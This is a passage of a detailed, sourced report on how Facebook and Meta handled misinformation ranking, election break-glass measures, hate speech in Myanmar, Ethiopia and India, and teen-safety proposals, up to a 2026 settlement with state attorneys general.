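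The team intended all three changes for crises. Facebook had by then demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, where staff reported a drop in inflammatory content. The demotion was temporary in those two countries and remained a proposal elsewhere.

**Pages and groups.** In April 2020, another team presented Zuckerberg with a plan to demote pages that used "manufactured virality", or tricks to make posts spread. According to TIME, these pages drew 19% of all views of pages but 64% of the views of misinformation on pages, so the plan would have hidden a lot of misinformation for each ordinary post it hid. After Zuckerberg's feedback, the employees set it aside for projects with a "clearer integrity impact". That reason is hard to accept given these figures, unless Zuckerberg doubted the measurements.

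Facebook eventually acted on group recommendations. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, it cancelled plans to resume recommending political and health groups, according to a Wall Street Journal (2023) article reprinted for a congressional hearing. The ban covered every user by default and directly addressed the cause identified in 2016. It probably fixed the problem of users joining through recommendations, although the article's account of the decision gives no figure for how far these joins fell.

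### Emergency measures around the 2020 election

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook prepared "break-glass" measures, temporary changes it could switch on if false claims or incitement spread quickly. One slowed posts that were going viral, and another gave more prominence to authoritative news sources. Investigators for the congressional committee on the Capitol attack, writing in Just Security, judged that Facebook applied many of the measures effectively before the vote.

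The outside data fit that judgement. González-Bailón and colleagues counted views of false posts with at least 100 reshares. Daily views fell from roughly 50 million in early July to almost none just before the election on 3 November. They jumped the day after the vote, fell again, and rose once more as Facebook withdrew measures between late November and mid-December. In the first half of December, the number of widely shared false posts grew about tenfold. By then, supporters of Donald Trump were organising the "Stop the Steal" campaign against the result.

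This evidence is observational. The decline began months before the main measures, which the researchers date from 9 October. The supply of false claims also changed from week to week, and Meta refused to give the academics details of what it had changed and when. Still, interest in politics normally grows before an election, so the near-disappearance of these posts is hard to explain without Facebook's intervention.

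According to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), Facebook rolled back as many as 22 of the measures after the election, then used the toolkit again on 6 January. Merrill and Oremus report, for example, that live video could earn up to 600 times the usual weight, which had helped several low-quality videos go viral, and that Facebook capped this at 60 only after the riot. Haugen said in an interview reported by Fortune (2021) that Facebook switched off its safeguards too early and that this contributed to the attack.

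Facebook rejected that conclusion. Guy Rosen, its vice president of integrity, wrote in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) that the temporary measures were a small part of a strategy meant to last through the inauguration, and that those who broke the law were responsible for the insurrection. Monika Bickert, another vice president, said in an interview clip published by Media Matters that safety measures had continued until March. Some clearly did, but the surge in December suggests that not all of those limiting false posts by ordinary users did.

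A company could have honest reasons to withdraw such measures, since permanent limits might suppress a lot of legitimate argument. Between July and December, the number of widely shared false political posts fell by 90%, but the number of widely shared political posts of all kinds also fell by about 70%. Some employees said Facebook withdrew the measures because it wanted the growth back. The measures probably met the test for a fix while they were in force, but Facebook chose not to keep them and did not clearly commit to using them again. Accountable Tech, a campaign group, quotes Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led the civic integrity team, complaining in August 2022 that Meta's plans for that year's elections mentioned no temporary ranking changes, which he called "a big step backwards from 2020".

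By then his old team no longer existed as a unit. In December 2020, Facebook moved its roughly 300 members into a larger organisation under Rosen, according to internal memos reported by Heath. When accused of dissolving the team, Bickert said it had become part of a bigger one. This is accurate about the staff, whom the memos reassigned. But elections and fragile countries no longer had a separate department whose head could argue for them. The change also came weeks before the Capitol attack, while the election result was still in dispute.

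### What the 2020 election experiments found

Facebook's broader defence was that ranking does more good than harm. In remarks quoted by Media Matters, Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, argued that people would see more hate speech and misinformation without ranking, because the software also works like a spam filter. A large experiment from the 2020 election supports part of his claim.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared randomly chosen users who were given a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, with users who kept the normal ranking from 24 September to 23 December 2020. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and reduced uncivil content by almost half. Users with this feed also spent far less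 time on the platform, but their political polarisation did not measurably change.

Two related experiments also changed what people saw without detectably changing their politics. In one, described in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), researchers removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. These participants saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources. They spent 64% more time on Facebook than the average American user, while the comparison group spent 73% more, so removing reshares cut time spent by about 5% (1.64 ÷ 1.73 = 0.95). This gives some idea of how much reshare limits might have reduced time on Facebook, although removing reshares for everyone could reduce it more, because people whose posts reach fewer users may also write fewer posts. In the other experiment, researchers cut content from politically like-minded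 sources by about a third.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*) found a serious problem with the comparison between chronological and normal feeds. Facebook made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its ranking during the experiment, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. The "normal" feed therefore showed people less from untrustworthy sources than usual. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around that time.

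Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout, the gap under ordinary ranking would have been about 22% (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78), roughly half as large. The size of the correction is uncertain because the dates overlap only partly and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, but Clegg could no longer rely on the full difference. Facebook's integrity staff had asked for a ranked feed with different points, not an end to ranking, and the 24% drop suggests that such a feed could work.

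The criticism weakens the finding on attitudes less, and later research has supported that finding. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that cut users' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% over several months. The reduction had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of content from these sources. The average user had seen little of it before the experiment. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that public debate exaggerates both average exposure and how much algorithms contribute to it.

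These results make it unlikely that a few months of Facebook's feed changed many Americans' political opinions. They provide little evidence about the feed's effect on parties, such as the Polish one that turned negative. When an experiment changes the feeds of only a small share of users, parties and publishers still have the same reasons to post outrage, and the treatment and control groups both live in the resulting political climate. A few months is also short compared with the years people spend on the platform. And since a tiny minority shared most of the misinformation, a study of average opinion could miss an effect on the people most likely to act on it.

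### Less news, then less fact-checking

After the Capitol attack, Facebook tried to reduce all political content. This did not require judging which posts were harmful, but it also affected accurate reporting. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents the decline in news and cites evidence that seeing news increases knowledge and reduces false beliefs. Reducing political content could therefore mean that people see fewer false posts but are also less able to recognise the ones they do see.

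In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and show more political content again. It replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and Meta publishes only if people who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been politically biased and the old system had made too many mistakes.

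The decision to stop using fact-checkers' ratings in the United States also affected ranking. During the 2020 election, Facebook reduced the reach of any Page with two "false" ratings in 90 days and any group with three, and in 2021 it extended penalties to individual users. *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* found that engagement per post fell significantly after a group or website had published two or more false links. Without the ratings, nothing triggers these penalties in the United States. Community Notes can inform a reader who sees a false post, but Meta said a note would not reduce the post's reach. By the test for remedies, Meta replaced a fix that worked with a weaker one.

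It is unclear how much more misinformation Americans now see. Meta's figures for early 2025 showed small increases in bullying and violent content on Facebook, but they do not cover misinformation. Outside researchers have lost two of their main tools. One was the fact-checkers' ratings that González-Bailón and colleagues used to identify false posts, which Meta no longer commissions in the United States. The other was the dataset used by Bagchi and colleagues, who noted in 2024 that Facebook had not updated it since 2022. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* describes how Piccardi and colleagues tested feeds without a company's help, using a browser extension and a language model to reorder the posts people saw. This method can test how a different ranking would affect people who install the extension, but it cannot measure how many false posts reach everyone else.

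## Warnings of ethnic violence in Myanmar, Ethiopia and India

Limits on reshares work in any language, but to remove a post that calls for a neighbour's death, Facebook needs a person or an automated system that can understand it. Facebook was much better equipped to do this in the United States than in Myanmar, Ethiopia or India, where activists, UN officials and its own employees warned the company about ethnic and religious hatred.

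### What protection in a country requires

Detecting incitement requires people who read the language and know its slang. In Burmese, "kalar" is an insult for the Rohingya and other Muslims, but it is also part of the word for chickpeas, so a filter that blocks it everywhere would also remove harmless posts about chickpeas.

Reviewers can't read every post, so Facebook also needs classifiers, software that learns from labelled examples to pick out posts that probably break the rules. Suppose people in a country write a million posts a day, 100 of them inciting violence, and reviewers have time to read 20,000. If they read at random, they will find about two of the 100. If a classifier picks the 20,000 most suspicious posts for them, they might find 70. People who know the language label the examples, so a country that lacks reviewers usually lacks a good classifier too.

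Local reporting channels cover what both of them miss. Residents may recognise that a rumour about a named person is dangerous long before a reviewer in another country does.

All of this takes months to build, so managers must rank a country as high risk before a crisis begins. In October 2021, Casey Newton reported from Haugen's documents that Facebook had sorted countries into tiers in late 2019, mainly for elections. Brazil, India and the United States were in the top tier and got "war rooms" with continuous monitoring. Most of the world was in the lowest tier, where staff would look at election material only if moderators escalated it.

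A company may fail to protect people because it did not know that hatred was spreading, because it knew but lacked the staff or software to respond, or because it knew and could have responded but chose not to. Better monitoring helps only in the first case.

### Myanmar

Facebook came to Myanmar in 2011 and soon became the only part of the internet that many people there used. By 2018 about 20 million of the country's 50 million people used it, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). The Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country, had faced discrimination for decades. In August 2017 the security forces began a campaign of killing and arson against them, and about 700,000 fled. Myanmar's government denies the allegations.

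Facebook had received warnings since 2013. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018), a Reuters investigation, described a talk that David Madden, a technology entrepreneur working in Myanmar, gave at Facebook's headquarters in 2015. Madden said he told officials there that people were using the platform to stir up hatred. About a dozen employees attended in person. In a private Facebook group with company staff, activists also complained that reporting a post took too many steps. Yet Reuters found that in early 2015 only two Burmese speakers were reviewing problem posts. Before that, most reviewers of Burmese content spoke English.

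After Madden's talk, Facebook could not plausibly claim ignorance of the general problem. It had too few Burmese-speaking reviewers, but only because it had not paid for more. At $50,000 each, a generous guess, 100 reviewers would have cost $5 million a year, or 0.03% of the $15.9 billion the company earned in 2017. Recruiting qualified Burmese speakers takes time, which could excuse a delay of some months, but leaving the shortage in place for years after a warning is better described as a decision not to act.

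In March 2018 a UN investigator said that Facebook had "turned into a beast". The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar concluded that year that social media had played a significant role and that Facebook had responded slowly and ineffectively. The mission did not measure how much of the violence Facebook had caused. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* records that the mission asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to real-world discrimination and violence.

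Amnesty's own investigation, published in 2022, went further, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified" incitement and substantially increased the risk of mass violence. The claim about amplification fits what Facebook's researchers had found about ranking elsewhere, but the claim about violence is harder to establish because the army planned and carried out the campaign and might have done so without Facebook. Even without proof that its product caused a massacre, a company has good reason to hire people who can read the language the threats are written in.

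Zuckerberg told US senators in April 2018 that Facebook was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers. By August it had an outside team of 60, according to AdNews' *Facebook 'losing the battle' to combat hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). That same month Stecklow reported more than 1,000 examples of posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. One, which called for fighting the Rohingya as Hitler had fought the Jews, had been online since December 2013.

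Facebook had meanwhile hired BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR interviewed 60 people there as well as Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control. Facebook published the result in November with a note by Warofka (2018), a product policy manager, titled *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*. Warofka conceded that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence, but also stressed BSR's view that Facebook alone could not repair the country's human rights situation. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) argued that news outlets had mistaken the assessment for a confession, perhaps because of Warofka's note, and that BSR's own text gave a different picture.

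Facebook now had 99 native speakers of Myanmar's languages reviewing content, about one for every 200,000 users. It began to remove misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence, and to show violent or dehumanising comments to fewer people while reviewers checked them. It also stopped offering Zawgyi to new users and started building converters for it. Many people in Myanmar used this older system for storing text, while most of the online world uses a standard called Unicode. The two systems store the same Burmese word as different strings of codes, so a classifier trained on one can miss the word in the other.

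As evidence of progress, Warofka reported that Facebook had acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2018 and had found 63% of them before any user reported them, up from 13% in late 2017. This shows that detection improved, but 63% is a share of the posts Facebook acted on, and nobody outside the company knew how many it had missed. The figure would have been the same whether Facebook had caught most of 100,000 hateful posts that quarter or about 6% of a million. The new measures came after the Rohingya had fled. They applied by default, so they were more than cosmetic, but Facebook did not publish an estimate of how much hate speech it missed, which was needed to show that they had solved the problem.

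Two Rohingya women sued Meta in the US, but a district court dismissed their case as too late, without a trial to test the evidence. In April 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal on different grounds, citing Section 230, a US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post (MediaPost, *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*). The women asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

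### Ethiopia

Facebook had much less excuse for being unprepared in Ethiopia because it had already admitted its failure in Myanmar. Nearly a year before war broke out in the northern region of Tigray in November 2020, David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to set up fast channels for local groups to report dangerous posts. Gathimba (2026) recalls this warning in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, an opinion piece critical of the company.

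Facebook correctly identified Ethiopia as a high-risk country but did not provide the staff and software that should have followed. CNN reported in October 2021, from Haugen's documents, that the company had put Ethiopia in its highest tier for countries at risk of conflict. In a December 2020 planning document quoted by the Wall Street Journal, a Facebook team called the risk in Ethiopia dire and wrote that in places like it, "our classifiers don't work, and we're largely blind to problems on our site." The Journal also reported that Facebook had too few employees who spoke some of the relevant languages. In March 2021, another internal report found that armed groups were using the platform to incite violence against minorities and that the existing measures were not enough.

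Facebook knew that Ethiopia was in danger but often could not identify the particular posts that made the danger worse, so its limits on reshares there were valuable. Gathimba objects that Facebook preferred such "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because it wanted to protect its engagement figures. That may have been a motive, but Facebook also had a practical reason to slow the spread of all posts, because few of its staff could read Amharic or Tigrinya. However, demotion can't replace removal when a post names a victim, because a few readers who live nearby may be enough to carry out an attack.

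The lawsuit in Kenya concerns posts of this kind. In October 2021 Facebook users began accusing Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in the city of Bahir Dar, of links to the Tigrayan rebels. According to Foxglove, a British group supporting the case, posts included his photograph and address. Some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to hurry. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. His son Abrham says he had repeatedly asked Facebook to take the posts down.

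Abrham Meareg sued Meta in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty adviser whom posts had falsely called a rebel agent, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They want Meta to demote incitement and employ enough moderators in the relevant languages. They also want two compensation funds worth £1.8 billion in total, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). They sued in Kenya because a contractor, Sama, had reviewed posts for Facebook in Nairobi.

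Meta replied that it was not registered in Kenya and that its terms of service send disputes to American courts. In the High Court of Kenya's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Judge Mugambi rejected the attempt to strike out the case and referred it to a bench of at least three judges. He found that it raised serious questions, including whether Meta's software discriminates between regions, but did not decide them. Meta then went to the Court of Appeal, and Foxglove's *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* reports that the parties were awaiting its decision after a hearing in July 2026. The High Court set a hearing for 12 November on whether the claimants may add new evidence. The case has not gone to trial nearly four years after they filed it, so the claim that Facebook's algorithm promoted the posts about Meareg remains an allegation.

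### India

India had more Facebook users than any other country, and Facebook put it in its top priority tier for elections, so managers could hardly have overlooked it. In February 2019 a Facebook researcher opened a test account there and, for three weeks, followed whatever groups, pages and videos the software recommended. During that time a suicide bomber killed about 40 Indian security personnel in Kashmir, and the feed filled with nationalist propaganda, false reports and gore. According to a leaked note reported by the New York Times and the Associated Press, the researcher saw "more images of dead people" in those three weeks than in their whole life.

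The test shows what the recommendations could show a new user who had expressed no interest in such material. One account can't establish what the average Indian user saw, because few people accept every recommendation and the attack made those weeks unusual. Facebook could easily have repeated the test with a thousand accounts.

Another internal study examined accounts and groups linked to the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist organisation with close ties to the governing party, the BJP. The researchers found posts comparing Muslims to pigs and dogs, and false claims that the Quran tells men to rape women in their families. They gave two reasons for Facebook's weak response. The company lacked adequate classifiers in Hindi and Bengali, so it never flagged much of the material. Staff had also chosen not to propose the RSS for designation as dangerous, "given political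 sensitivities".

Facebook said it had introduced hate speech classifiers in Hindi in 2018 and in Bengali in 2020, and classifiers for violence and incitement in 2021. This statement is compatible with the study, because a classifier can exist and still miss most of what it should find. ITPro's *Facebook hit with $150 billion lawsuit over Myanmar hate speech* adds that the company failed to stop anti-Muslim hate speech in the north-eastern state of Assam.

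The best evidence of political influence on Facebook's moderation comes from a case in India in which language was not the obstacle. Newley Purnell and Jeff Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal in August 2020 that Facebook staff had concluded that T. Raja Singh, a BJP legislator, should be banned under the company's rules on dangerous individuals. Singh had said that Rohingya immigrants should be shot. Ankhi Das, Facebook's head of public policy in India, opposed the ban. According to current and former employees, she told staff that punishing politicians from the ruling party would hurt the company's business in India. A Facebook spokesman confirmed that she had raised the political consequences but said they were not the only factor. Facebook banned Singh a few weeks after the article appeared.

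Facebook did not act against Singh until reporters exposed the case, although its own staff had judged that he broke its rule and it had the means to enforce it. A foreign company that removes elected politicians from its platform interferes in another country's democracy, which is a reason for caution, but Facebook had written the rule itself. Das also had to keep good relations with the government whose allies she was protecting.

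### How the effort was divided

In 2020, Facebook employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours finding, labelling or removing information that the company considered false or misleading, according to leaked documents reported by the Journal. Only 13% of those hours, about 416,000, went to content from outside the United States. The New York Times reported the same split in the budget for time spent classifying misinformation, with 87% going to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world.

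These figures cover only working time on misinformation, not all spending on safety, and they do not show how Facebook divided its work on hate speech or incitement. A spokesman objected that they omit independent fact-checkers, most of whom work outside the United States. The split may also have been unusually lopsided because 2020 was an American election year.

Even so, these reasons don't easily explain so large an imbalance. *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* (Kissane, 2023) counted 270 million American users out of 3 billion, or 9%. If the American share was about 10% in 2020, each American user got roughly 60 times as many hours of this work as a user elsewhere (87 ÷ 10, divided by 13 ÷ 90). To bring the ratio down to two, fact-checkers and other uncounted workers would have had to add more than 12 million hours abroad. The Journal also found that outside the United States, Facebook spent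 almost three times as many hours on "brand safety", which includes keeping adverts away from content that advertisers dislike, as on this work, so it evidently could find staff abroad when advertisers' money depended on it.

### Meta's reply and the later evidence

When the documents came out in 2021, Facebook said about 15,000 people reviewed its content in more than 70 languages. It said that in Ethiopia it had hired staff with local expertise and expanded its capacity to review Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. This was clearly an improvement on the two Burmese speakers it had in 2015, but the figures don't show how many people reviewed each language.

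Outsiders therefore have to test the system. In June 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted 12 adverts in Amharic that contained hate speech, including calls to kill people. Facebook approved all 12, and the group withdrew them before anyone could see them. After Facebook admitted the mistake, it approved two more. The test was small and covered only adverts, which go through a different process from ordinary posts. But the hate speech should have been easier to catch in adverts, because Facebook checks them before it shows them.

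Ethiopian members of Meta's "trusted partner" programme, which gives chosen organisations a direct line for reporting dangerous posts, had similar trouble and complained that the company responded complacently. Gathimba writes that one partner was told that Facebook's staff were not "arbiters of truth". That answer makes little sense when a partner reports a threat, though it may be fair when the post makes a disputed political claim.

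In 2023 Meta closed the Nairobi review centre run by Sama, eliminating more than 200 jobs. It moved the work to another contractor, Majorel, so the closure does not prove that coverage fell. But according to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, former moderators claim in a separate lawsuit that Meta told Majorel not to hire them. If they are right, Meta turned away people who had spent years learning to recognise incitement in these languages.

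In January 2025, Meta announced that its software would concentrate on illegal and severe violations and that it would wait for users to report lesser ones. This partly reverses its approach in Myanmar, where it had presented a rise in violations detected before any user reported them as its main sign of progress. Amnesty International's *Meta’s New Content Policies Risk Fueling More Mass Violence and Genocide* (2025) accused the company of removing protections meant to prevent a recurrence. Amnesty's warning is a forecast, and direct calls for violence should still count as severe. The policy is weaker against the posts that come before such calls, which describe a minority as snakes or dogs but don't urge anyone to act.

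The EU's Digital Services Act requires Meta to publish how many people review content in each of the Union's official languages, but the requirement does not cover Amharic, Tigrinya or Burmese. Gathimba reported in November 2026 that the truce in Tigray had collapsed, so the question of how many people can review posts in the region's languages is urgent again.

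## How proposed protections for teenagers were approved, weakened or delayed

Facebook's executives largely decided what happened to employees' proposals for protecting teenagers. The company could build each feature and test it on its own users, so it did not have the excuse it had in Ethiopia, where it often could not read the posts that endangered people.

The school districts' brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*, gives the most detailed account of the companies' decisions. As with any plaintiffs' brief, its dates, test results and lists of who recommended what deserve more weight than the angry chat messages it quotes.

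### From proposal to decision

A researcher or product team that found a problem would propose a change and, if managers agreed, run an A/B test that measured the harm alongside engagement and revenue. The growth team, which worked to increase the number of users, separately forecast losses that would build up too slowly for a short test to detect. Policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being staff could then give their views before senior executives decided. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard working paper that draws on Haugen's documents, quotes a former employee as saying that nothing with large implications for advertising revenue would pass without approval from the top, "namely Mark".

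Some proposals were never tested. In 2021 a team wanted to try Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling, as the default for new teenage users. Leadership refused because it considered the feature a "one-way door", which the company could not withdraw after launch without looking bad. The worry was realistic, but refusing the test also prevented the company from learning whether the default worked. Under this reasoning, the more parents would object to losing a protection, the harder it is to test.

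Other proposals did not get an executive's approval. Employees built software to recognise posts likely to make people feel worse about their looks, so that Instagram could recommend fewer of them to teenagers. They had found that for one teenager in ten, such posts made up 57% of the recommendations in Explore, the app's page for discovering new accounts. A former employee testified that Mosseri did not approve the project, and two people who had worked on it left.

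The company also limited how far a change to ranking could worsen its safety metrics. According to a technical document quoted in the brief, the limit was 0.24% for teenagers and 0.1% for users in general. The difference may have a statistical reason, since tests on a smaller group give noisier results, but the looser limit still allowed changes that were worse for teenagers. Meta's expert witness agreed it was plausible that the limits protected teenagers less than they should have.

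### Hiding like counts

Project Daisy, which Facebook announced in November 2019, hid the number of likes on a post from everyone except its author. The company tested it extensively on Instagram and, in Australia only, on the Facebook app.

On Instagram, revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. Clicks on adverts fell by about 0.9% and, according to the brief, time spent fell by 0.29%. But teenagers and adults compared their like counts with other people's less often. According to one internal document, users would be "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves", although employees told Zuckerberg that overall well-being had not changed. The two findings are compatible, because a feature can relieve one worry without changing someone's overall mood enough for a survey to detect it.

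The researchers tentatively recommended hiding like counts on Instagram but called it "a judgment call". They advised against doing so on the Facebook app, where older users had barely worried about likes. Teenagers there had reported much the same benefits as on Instagram, but they made up only about 5% of the app's users. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* criticises the company for basing its decision on the majority's indifference when it could have hidden the counts for teenagers alone.

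Staff planned to launch hidden like counts on Instagram on 3 March 2020. A later document set out two options for executives: launch the feature with further research, or block it because it missed commercial targets, including one for revenue. Zuckerberg wrote that there was "something nice about not quantifying" likes but remained unconvinced that a full launch would help. Instagram released the feature in May 2021 as a setting that users had to find and switch on, explaining that some people had found hidden counts beneficial and others annoying.

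Only 0.72% of users chose the setting to hide like counts after the launch, fewer than the company had expected. Among young Instagram users, 3.48% turned it on between January 2023 and March 2025. These figures support calling the 2021 release a cosmetic patch. If the full version cost 1% of revenue, a version used by 0.72% of people would cost about 0.007%. The benefit would shrink roughly in proportion, though perhaps somewhat less if the people who most disliked the counts were the ones who looked for the setting.

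### Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery

In October 2019 Facebook temporarily banned Instagram filters that mimic plastic surgery. It then consulted 18 outside experts, a large majority of whom recommended a ban. An internal review of published research linked edited selfies to body dissatisfaction and eating disorders. Much of this evidence could not establish how much harm the filters did, because people who already dislike their looks may use them more. But teenage girls were among the heaviest users, and the company already knew from its surveys that many of them had trouble with body image.

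According to the states' complaint against Meta, as reported by Fortune (2023), Zuckerberg cancelled a meeting on the subject in early April 2020 and then vetoed the ban. He dismissed the concerns as "paternalistic". Mosseri and Fidji Simo, who ran the Facebook app, had supported the ban. From May, people could again make and share the filters, but Instagram would not promote them in its effects gallery.

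One senior executive told Zuckerberg by email that this was the wrong decision. The executive had hoped for "a moderately protective stance" towards minors. She or he had two teenage daughters, one of whom had twice gone to hospital partly because of body dysmorphia, obsessive distress about one's appearance. An internal summary of the decision listed growth among the main considerations and said that any restriction could send users elsewhere. The brief quotes no test that measured this loss of users, so Facebook appears to have given up the protection to avoid a loss it had only assumed.

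This was a refusal to act. Teenagers could still get the filters from one another, although keeping them out of the gallery probably reduced their use a little, which is the best argument for calling the outcome a cosmetic patch instead. Zuckerberg's objection is also weaker for a 13-year-old than for an adult, and a ban limited to minors would have answered most of it.

### Private accounts

Only approved followers can see the posts on a private Instagram account. In August 2018, Guy Rosen warned Mosseri about strangers finding and messaging girls on the company's apps, which he said was "where all the bad stuff happens". In autumn 2019, a researcher interviewed users in Los Angeles, and almost all thought that younger and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher recommended making accounts private by default for every teenager and limiting tags, mentions and group messages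 from strangers.

The growth team forecast that a stricter default would lose the company 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. In April 2020, leadership told the well-being researchers that the default would not change. According to the brief, it also asked them for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made". The researchers had privately called the decision "pretty much" the worst case, but they then wrote an internal note arguing that a stricter default would stop new users from forming good connections with people they did not know. This came close to suppression, since leadership asked researchers to argue for a conclusion they had not reached, but the original findings stayed on file.

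The proposal came up again in August 2020. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended "Launch Now", and only the growth team wrote "Don't Launch (Now)". The growth team forecast that after five years, 2.2% fewer teenagers would be using the company's products each day. That would be about 480,000 of the roughly 22 million American teenagers who then opened Instagram daily. The company also estimated that the default would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. This figure was a forecast too, and some of those interactions were probably mere nuisances, but even a small share of serious cases would matter. Facebook did not launch the default that year, and one employee later wrote that "the growth impact was too high".

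In 2021 the company released a weaker version, which showed new users under 16 a choice between a public and a private account with "private" already selected. Existing teenage users kept their settings. Facebook also announced in March 2021 that adults could no longer message teenagers who did not follow them. But in February 2022, employees discovered that half of all message requests to teenagers still came from adults. The block failed when the company did not know the sender's age, and it let through people outside the United States who merely claimed to be teenagers.

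In September 2024, about five years after the researcher's recommendation, Meta announced Instagram Teen Accounts, which extended private accounts by default to all teenagers. This was probably a fix, since it reached most affected users without requiring them to do anything. That classification is open to dispute because Meta has not published data on how much unwanted contact fell. Making posts private also does not change the software that suggests accounts to follow. An internal audit in 2022 found that in a single day this software had recommended to teenagers 1.4 million accounts that might belong to people who behaved inappropriately towards children.

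### Time limits and night-time notifications

Safety teams had been proposing ways to silence notifications since 2017. Company data later showed that 43.3% of the teenagers active in a given week had at least one session between midnight and 4 a.m. Among teenagers who spent 25 minutes or more on Instagram late every night, more than a third of that use began within five minutes of a notification. Some of them were probably awake and would have opened the app anyway, so silencing notifications would prevent less late-night use than these figures suggest. An A/B test could have measured how much it would prevent.

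In March 2020, the company's main answer to excessive use was a display of how long people had spent on its apps. Employees had found that it gave the wrong times, and they considered removing it. They kept it partly because without it the company "wouldn't have the credibility we now have" with mental health organisations. The company valued this cosmetic patch for the credibility it brought, even though it misled users.

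Instagram introduced Take a Break in 2021 as an optional feature, after staff had predicted that more than 99% of teenagers would not use it. Only 0.45% used it. Instagram announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Even if that is true, it amounts to about four in every thousand teenagers. Quiet Mode, which silences notifications, followed in 2023, and 0.26% of Instagram users turned it on.

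In the company's own research, teenagers had said they would use a feature that limited notifications to certain hours, and employees knew that few people ever opened the settings menu, so such low figures may not mean that teenagers didn't want the tools. Since 2024, Teen Accounts have by default muted notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. and told teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes in a day. Muting is a plausible fix for the notifications, but the reminder still relies on teenagers to stop, which they may already find hard.

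### What the settlement adds

The settlement with state attorneys general turned several of these proposals into legal obligations. A judge entered it on 26 August 2026, and PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta has six months to change its products. The settlement terms in the table come from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), except for the parental exception on likes, which comes from a legal analysis by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI).

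| Original proposal | Voluntary version | Use of optional tools | Settlement terms for under-18s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide like counts for everyone (2019) | Optional setting (2021) | 0.72% of users; 3.48% of young users in 2023–25 | Counts hidden unless a supervising parent decides otherwise |
| Ban cosmetic surgery filters (2019) | Filters allowed but not promoted (2020) | No figure | Ban |
| Make all teenagers' accounts private (2019) | Preselected for new users under 16 (2021); default for all teenagers (2024) | 0.08% of young users limited strangers' comments and messages | No separate rule on private accounts; stronger age checks |
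| Quiet hours (2017) and Take a Break by default (2021) | Optional tools (2021, 2023); muted nights and a 60-minute reminder by default (2024) | 0.45% for Take a Break; 0.26% for Quiet Mode | Two hours a day, no access from midnight to 6 a.m., no notifications at night or in school hours |

Only a parent can lift the two-hour daily limit or the night-time block. The daily limit applies to Facebook and Instagram combined, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The settlement goes well beyond what Meta's employees had proposed on time limits, but on filters it mainly restores their proposal for minors. Meta may have already done some of what they proposed on filters, because a summary by Expert Institute refers to "existing blocks".

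### Independent tests of Teen Accounts

Arturo Béjar, the former engineer whose survey counted unwanted sexual advances, began testing Instagram's safety tools in March 2025. He repeated the tests in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) gives the results.

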